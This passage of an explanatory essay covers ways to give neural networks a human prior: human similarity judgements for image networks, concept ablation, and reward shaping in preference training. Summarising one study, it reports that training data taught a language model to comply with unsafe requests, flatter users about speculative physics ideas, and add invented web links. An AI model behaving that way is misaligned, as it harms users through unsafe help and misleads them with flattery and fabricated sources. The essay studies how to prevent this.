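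The evidence that human judgements helped is less direct for the test with unfamiliar breeds. The teacher also improved after training on the judgements it had generated, and some students overtook it on one version of the test. The researchers take this as a sign that the human part mattered more here. That is plausible, but the networks may also have benefited from how the sets of pictures were put together.

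A network trained only on the ten million judgements did almost as well as the other students on two of the four breed-style tests. But when learning ImageNet's categories from one picture each, it reached about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. So a human sense of similarity helps with broad categories but doesn't replace learning from large amounts of data.

This study tests two ideas from Christiano's scheme, that a human prior improves generalization under a shift and that a model trained on a limited number of human judgements can stand in for people on new material. The researchers checked the stand-in against similarity ratings from 49 new participants, using 200 pairs of photographs on which students of the adjusted and unadjusted teachers disagreed most. The participants' ratings correlated at 0.64 with those of the adjusted teacher's student and at −0.12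 with those of the unadjusted teacher's student. However, the study has no readable background model. The human prior ends up in the students' weights, where people can't inspect it.

*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) applies a similar method to videos of social situations. Fine-tuning a network on people's similarity judgements raised the share of variation in those judgements that it could explain from 4.3% to 16.0%. The maximum is about 21%, because people's judgements are inconsistent. The networks recognized actions as well as before, but this does not show that the human prior helped.

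*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained to sort pictures into a few very broad categories matched human similarity judgements better than every pretrained network in the comparison, many of which had learned from far more data. Developers may therefore be able to get part of the human prior by using broad labels, which still come from people, instead of collecting millions of judgements.

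*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares networks by how easily people can interpret them. Networks that agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, tended to be easier to interpret. Agreement about fine visual detail did not show the same pattern. This is encouraging for Barnes's annotated network, because a network organized around human categories should need fewer strange annotations. But the finding is only a correlation, and the study did not ask people to use the networks' features to label new cases.

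### Vetoing a concept

People could also contribute their prior by rejecting particular concepts. The crowd workers who struck out irrelevant words in 2016 did this for a simple text classifier. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which does it inside a language model. Suppose a model represents a concept by a direction v, a list of numbers of length 1, in its internal state h. Replacing h with

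h − (h·v)v

removes whatever h contains in that direction. If developers do this throughout fine-tuning, the model can't use the concept to fit the examples, so training has to fit them some other way. In the husky case, they would remove the direction for snow and leave those for fur and ears.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that researchers had mostly tried this method and related ones on small, artificial datasets with a planted flaw. They tested several related methods on Dolci, a public dataset that developers use to turn language models into assistants. Each prompt in Dolci comes with two responses, one that training should make more likely and one that it should make less likely.

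The researchers first predicted what the data would teach. They used a sparse autoencoder to group a model's features into broader concepts, then looked for concepts that appeared more often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. Then they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the data. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed, and 58% when they made separate predictions for particular kinds of prompt. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the method succeeded at predicting a network's behavior on familiar cases.

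Some of what they found was plainly unwanted. Many examples rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and after training it did comply with more of them. Other examples taught it to flatter people with speculative ideas about physics, or to add web links, nearly all invented, when people asked about sensitive problems. Christiano wanted people to be able to see what a system has learned from D, and this method shows them some of that before training.

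Bhalla and colleagues explain the veto with a standard result about this kind of training. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, the ideal trained model gives it a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β),

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If s(x,y) measures how strongly a response expresses an unwanted concept, developers can replace r with

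r − λs,

so that responses no longer gain from expressing it. The researchers call this reward shaping. They also tried removing the examples or words that expressed the concept, adding a prompt that asked for it during training, and pushing the model's internal state towards it during training. The last two sound perverse, but they work by the same logic: if something else already accounts for the concept, the model has no reason to learn it.

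Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. It also kept much of the gain in general ability that the training was meant to provide.

Vetoes were much less precise when concepts were related. The researchers tried to stop Llama from learning one formatting habit at a time, such as bold type, emoji or tables. Every method also reduced the other habits. Vetoes based on sparse autoencoder features had the smallest side effects but removed less of the targeted habit.

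The results were weakest for behaviour that depends on context. The researchers chose four examples, including the flattery about physics and the invented links, and even with the best method for each, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. Writing fan fiction on objectionable themes, another of the four, became more common even after the researchers removed the matching examples. They found many more such examples in data from an earlier stage of training, so the model had already learned the behaviour, and rewarding fan fiction in general may have been enough to strengthen it.

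Developers can also specify a veto in ordinary language. *Coffee* (2025) lets them name an unwanted concept before fine-tuning an image-generation model, without first having to find that concept inside the network. The training then keeps the model's representation of users' prompts from moving closer to or further from the concept.

### A veto compared with a full prior

Vetoing a concept is much easier for people than evaluating Prior(z), because they only have to recognize that the concept shouldn't matter, not assign a probability to a page of claims.

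Reward shaping also has an advantage on large datasets because it applies a penalty for every example. Prior(z) enters Christiano's score only once, so the snow rule's gain of 0.02 nats per photograph eventually outweighed it. A penalty of 0.02 nats per photograph for using snow would cancel that gain whether D held 500 photographs or a billion. Removing the concept would prevent the gain entirely.

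The same feature makes a mistaken veto harder to correct. If people wrongly reject a concept, no amount of data can restore it, whereas with Prior(z) enough evidence eventually overcomes a prejudice. A veto also doesn't rank the explanations that remain. After people have ruled out snow, the network may rely on the dogs' collars, and someone has to notice that too.

Most importantly, a veto applies to a concept, but people usually object to a claim. They object to the claim that snow makes a dog a husky, not to snow itself, and they would accept that the huskies in this collection were photographed on snow. Prior(z) can distinguish between these claims, but a method that removes snow from the network can't. Flattery about physics may pose a similar problem, since people reject the combination of a manner and a subject. A veto also depends on people recognizing the concept. If the network's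 best concept has no human name, they can judge it only from examples.

### When the implausible pattern is real

Some patterns that people would reject turn out to be true. Fragment length, an unexpected clue used by the Alzheimer's classifier that Goodfire studied, may be an example. Preventing the classifier from using it would probably have made the classifier worse.

Suppose a question is equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and a strange-looking clue points to the right answer 60% of the time. A forecaster loses 0.693 nats per question without the clue and 0.673 with it, so rejecting a genuine clue of this strength increases the loss by 0.02 nats per question. The snow rule fitted D better by exactly this margin, and the score on D is the same whether or not the clue is genuine.

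If the clue becomes worthless in D*, a forecaster who still relies on it does about 0.02 nats worse per question than one who ignores it. So in this example, people should reject the clue only if they think it is more likely than not to stop working. A human prior improves accuracy when people are good at judging which patterns will last, and reduces it when they mistake unfamiliar patterns for accidental ones.

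Some of the experiments show that a human-like prior can reduce accuracy. Ellis found that fitting the model only for accuracy, and not to people's answers, made it slightly more accurate than people but a worse match for them. So the most human prior wasn't quite the most accurate one, even for concepts that psychologists had designed.

In the study of image networks, the SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognizing corrupted photographs and artistic pictures of objects. SigLIP2, a stronger successor, gained almost nothing on the tests with unusual pictures and lost accuracy on some. Networks that started weaker generally gained more. This suggests that human judgements help most where a network's training has left gaps, and that the benefit could shrink as networks improve. Bhalla and colleagues also found that a very strong penalty on flattery reduced general ability while hardly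 changing the flattery.

A learner can also copy people's mistakes. One of the logical concepts, "wudsy", meant the largest shape, provided it was also blue. If the shapes were a large green triangle and a small blue circle, neither was wudsy. Many people seem to have learned "the largest blue shape" instead, so they would have chosen the circle. Ellis's model learned the same wrong rule. This is a success for a psychologist, because the model explains an error that people make, but it would not have helped a developer who wanted correct answers on D*.

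Muttenthaler and colleagues describe human judgement as full of flaws and contradictions, and leave the question of how networks can learn from people without adopting these to future work. Christiano's answer would be to use better judgements. In the researchers' similarity test, people worked without help and typically took about three seconds to make the harder choices. His scheme calls for judgements that people would still endorse after careful thought and with help from capable assistants, which might well have caught the mistake about the blue circle.
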